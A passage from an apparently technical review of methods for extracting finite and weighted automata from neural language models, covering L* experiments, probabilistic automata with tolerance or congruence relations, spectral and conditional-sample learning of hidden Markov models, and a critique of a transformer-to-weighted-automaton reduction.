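They also ran plain L* on three of the bracket languages, giving it only a verdict on each whole string. It failed to recover any of them from 1,000 strings. They had sampled from the model without truncation so that some strings would be rejected, but about 99.5% were still accepted. A hypothesis that accepts too many strings can be consistent with such a sample. With the labels, nearly all the progress on bracket languages came from the case that needs generation, which accounted for all but one of the repairs when the algorithm recovered the full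 machine.

Parity went differently because the model was imperfect. Its sampled strings were all correct, as the first section described, yet the algorithm found extra states in seven of the ten runs with 1,000 strings, a count implied by the reported averages. Each time, the cause was a stopping label. At some prefix where the sampled string continued, the model would have allowed an end that Parity forbids, or forbidden one that Parity allows. Seven runs in ten suggests that about one string in 800 carried such a label, so a learner with an error tolerance of 1% would usually have accepted the two-state machine, which that tolerance permits.

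The model seems to lose count in long runs of 0s. It wrongly rejected a string with a single 1 followed by ten 0s and wrongly accepted one with two 1s separated by nine 0s. The researchers checked the 1,000 shortest errors that the extracted automaton predicted, and the model made 987 of them.

For the other languages, longer training removed the errors found earlier. An undertrained model of the smallest bracket language had yielded an automaton with 189 states instead of 8.

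### Prompted language models and the limits of scale

An appendix applies the method to two general language models, versions of Meta's Byte Latent Transformer with one and seven billion parameters. These read text byte by byte, which avoids a large vocabulary. The prompt described a language in English and gave a few example strings. The researchers restricted the output to the relevant symbols, treated a line break as the end symbol, and used top-p sampling with p = 0.9. They extracted an automaton from 100 strings and scored it on 1,000 new ones. The table also gives the score of the automaton for the language described in the prompt.

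| Language in the prompt | 1B: states found | 1B: extracted / intended score | 7B: states found | 7B: extracted / intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10)* | 10 | 100% / 0% | 3 | 100% / 100% |
| No 000 | 7 | 99.5% / 0% | 35 | 99.6% / 0% |
| 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 61 | 99.8% / 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% / 76.6% |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2% / 0% | 39 | 98.1% / 2.7% |
| One bracket type, depth 4 | 53 | 94.0% / 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% / 73.3% |

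The extracted automata describe the models far better than the intended automata do. The zeros overstate the errors, because one wrong label makes the whole string count as wrong. In the first row, the smaller model's extracted language differs from (10)* in only two strings. The sampling rule also matters, since the same comparison gave over 500 wrong strings with p = 0.95 instead of 0.9.

Running two models' extracted automata in parallel also shows where the models differ. On the bracket language, the smaller model wrongly accepted strings with one or two brackets left open. On 0\*1\*0\*1\*, the larger model was sometimes too strict and excluded 00000.

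The method failed when the researchers added a second bracket type. The larger model produced valid strings less than 30% of the time, and the algorithm passed 1,000 states without finding a consistent automaton. An intermediate automaton with about 384 states scored 64%.

That failure is typical. The table grows as it does for L*, so 1,000 states, 1,000 endings and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require about 10^11 runs of the model. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that poorly trained models tend to need thousands of states and that some extractions hadn't finished after a day. They also point out that most language models can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. An automaton over tokens may treat two such splits differently, so it isn't an automaton over text.

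### When the probabilities matter

Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a symbol with probability 0.03 from one with probability 0.9. To keep the probabilities, a learner can infer a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), in which each state has a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. In the natural analogue of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two prefixes lead to the same state if their next-symbol distributions are equal and stay equal whenever the same string is appended to both.

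If the learner requires exact agreement between a trained network's probabilities, it will create a new state for almost every prefix, because two prefixes that ought to be equivalent will give slightly different values, such as 0.4987 and 0.5012. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore introduced a tolerance t, under which two distributions match if no symbol's probability differs by more than t.

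If two prefixes match whenever their next-symbol probabilities are within a tolerance t, matching is not transitive, so it doesn't sort prefixes into groups. Suppose t = 0.1 and the probability of a 1 after three prefixes is 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The first prefix matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. The learner can't tell whether there are two states here or which of them the middle prefix belongs to. The proof that L* stops with the smallest automaton relies on sorting prefixes into groups at every step.

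Weiss and colleagues get around this by clustering. Their algorithm fills a table with next-symbol probabilities, groups similar rows, and splits groups until all the rows in a group match and each symbol leads from a group to only one group. The resulting automaton depends on the initial clustering and is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. Whenever the algorithm stops, the automaton's probabilities are guaranteed to be within a tolerance t of the network's, but only for the prefixes in the table.

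The method recovered the correct structure of small target automata from recurrent networks, including those for probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita languages. Of ten harder benchmark languages, it did best on three, but simple tables that predict the next symbol from the last few symbols did better on six, often by a wide margin. The choice of t could strongly affect the result. On one benchmark, with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted a one-state automaton that disagreed with the network about the most likely next symbol 38% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no cut-offs for rare prefixes, it found 152 states and disagreed 9% of the time.

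*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tolerance with a relation that, unlike the tolerance, sorts distributions into groups. One option divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and calls two distributions equivalent if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. Other options require the two distributions to rank the symbols in the same order, or to have the same r most likely symbols. Two prefixes then share a state if adding the same string to both always gives equivalent distributions.

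Any such relation is transitive, and adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes leaves them equivalent. These properties are enough for the Myhill–Nerode construction, so a smallest automaton again exists. A tree-based version of L* finds it if the number of classes is finite and the equivalence queries are exact. With sampled equivalence queries, Angluin's guarantee applies instead. The truncated support fits the same scheme if two distributions count as equivalent when the sampling rule keeps the same symbols for both.

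The borders between groups are arbitrary. With κ = 2, the probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different groups, while 0.01 and 0.49 share one. Weiss and colleagues had considered this approach but thought it might be too aggressive at the edges of the intervals. Mayr and colleagues respond by choosing the relation to suit the purpose. If a system only ever uses the most likely symbol, the automaton only needs to preserve that symbol.

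The choice of relation had a large effect on the automaton's size. From a network trained on short DNA sequences, the learner extracted 811 states with κ = 10, 299 with rankings, 79 with the top symbol, and 54 with a relation that compared only the combined probability of A and T with that of C and G. All four runs ended by passing a check at ε = δ = 0.05. On a network trained on system logs with 30 symbols, every run hit the limit of 10,000 seconds. With κ = 3, the unfinished automaton had 660 states and an error of 3% on test logs. A relation that required the same ranking of the top six symbols produced 8,837 states and was wrong on every log.

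### Conditional samples and low-rank models

Some simple models have no useful PDFA. Suppose a model picks one of two coins at random and tosses it for the whole string, and the choice of coin is hidden. One coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 depends on the surplus of 1s over 0s so far. It is 0.5 for a surplus of zero, 0.82 for one and 0.89 for two.

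A PDFA has finitely many states, so it must send two prefixes with different surpluses, i < j, to the same state. After i further 0s, the true predictions are 0.5 for the first prefix and at least 0.82 for the second, but the PDFA gives the same prediction for both. That prediction is off by at least 0.16 for one of them, so no PDFA stays within a tolerance of t = 0.1 everywhere.

This model is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. Its predictions can be arranged in a matrix with a row for every prefix and a column for every possible ending of a given length, where each cell holds the probability of that ending after that prefix. The matrix has infinitely many different rows, but each is a weighted average of the same two rows, one for each coin, so the matrix has rank 2. In general, a hidden Markov model with r hidden states has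 a matrix of rank at most r.

Plain samples are enough to learn some of these models. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, estimate the probabilities of sequences of any length from the first few symbols of many sampled sequences. Their method requires, among other things, that no hidden state's distribution over symbols is a mixture of the others'. Without such conditions, learning can be as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. For example, a model could write ℓ random bits and then a last bit that indicates, with a 10% chance of error, whether the number of 1s at a secret set of positions is odd. The matrix for this model has rank at most 2 at every position, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret positions from random samples.

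A learner that can choose the prefix can easily find the secret set of a noisy parity. It supplies ℓ bits with a single 1 at position i and samples the last bit 37 times. The noise is fresh each time, so a majority vote almost certainly shows whether i is in the set. Repeating this for each of the ℓ positions recovers the whole set.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) turned this advantage into a general method modelled on L*. A learner that can see exact conditional probabilities can approximate any hidden Markov model in polynomial time. If it can only draw samples after a chosen prefix, the running time also depends on a property of the model called fidelity. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed that dependence with an efficient algorithm for every low-rank distribution.

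Their algorithm stores a few rows of the matrix, chosen so that every other row is a combination of them with coefficients that are not large. Each stored row is only an estimate, and a large coefficient would multiply its error. For the two coins, the prefixes of all 1s and all 0s would work, because the predictions after any other prefix of the same length are a weighted average of the predictions after these two. The rows are exponentially long, so the algorithm has to work with them through samples.

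This result assumes a small rank rather than the regular support assumed by the theorem for L*nsp, but nobody has shown that large language models have small rank. Its output is a procedure that generates strings with nearly the same probabilities as the original model. This is useful for copying a model, but it doesn't give a list of states to someone who wants to inspect the model's rules.

### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

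A weighted automaton may follow many paths at once as it reads a string, each with a numerical weight, and its output is the sum of those weights. A function on strings has a weighted automaton with r states exactly when the matrix of its values, with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, has rank at most r. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* claims the first formal reduction from transformers to these machines. The reduction covers transformers with one attention layer, converting them first into recurrent networks and then into weighted automata.

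The problem starts with the conversion to a recurrent network. For the last symbol of a string, attention computes a query vector, scores every earlier position against it, and averages the positions' value vectors with weights based on the scores. The paper's recurrent network maintains this average as it reads from left to right, but it uses the last symbol's query from the first step, before it has read that symbol. The construction therefore gives a separate recurrent network for each fixed query, not one that works for all strings.

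This can be fixed for a single layer. In the paper's definition, the query depends only on the last symbol, so a network could keep a separate running average for every symbol in the alphabet and choose the right one at the end. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its state would be 100,000 times larger. The fix fails for a second layer, where the query depends on the whole prefix and can take infinitely many values. The formulas also wrongly divide by the total weight in the output step, although the running update already produces a normalised average. Removing that division corrects them.

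The second conversion fills the matrix with the network's outputs for all prefixes and endings up to some length θ, and keeps only its largest components. If the rank is r, the automaton is exact up to length θ. But the rank can be unbounded even for the simplest attention. Suppose all the scores are equal and the value is 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0, so that the output is the share of 1s in the string. For a prefix of i 1s and an ending of j 0s, the output is i/(i + j). The matrix of these numbers has full rank at every size, so no weighted automaton computes this average exactly on all strings.

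An approximation on short strings could still be good, because the components of such matrices shrink quickly. The paper's error bound allows for this, but the bound depends on how much the truncation discards, and the paper does not limit that amount for a trained transformer. The size of the matrix is a plainer obstacle. It has about 4.2 million cells with two symbols and θ = 10, and about 10^20 with 100,000 tokens and θ = 2. The paper reports no experiments and names this exponential growth as its main barrier.

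It also proposes a statistical test of whether a black-box model's distribution is close to that of a known weighted automaton. The test is supposed to accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above. No finite number of samples can achieve this, because two models can lie on opposite sides of ε and be almost identical. A workable test would need separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them. Even then, the stated number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of strings up to the cut-off length. For a cut-off of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is roughly 10^48 samples.
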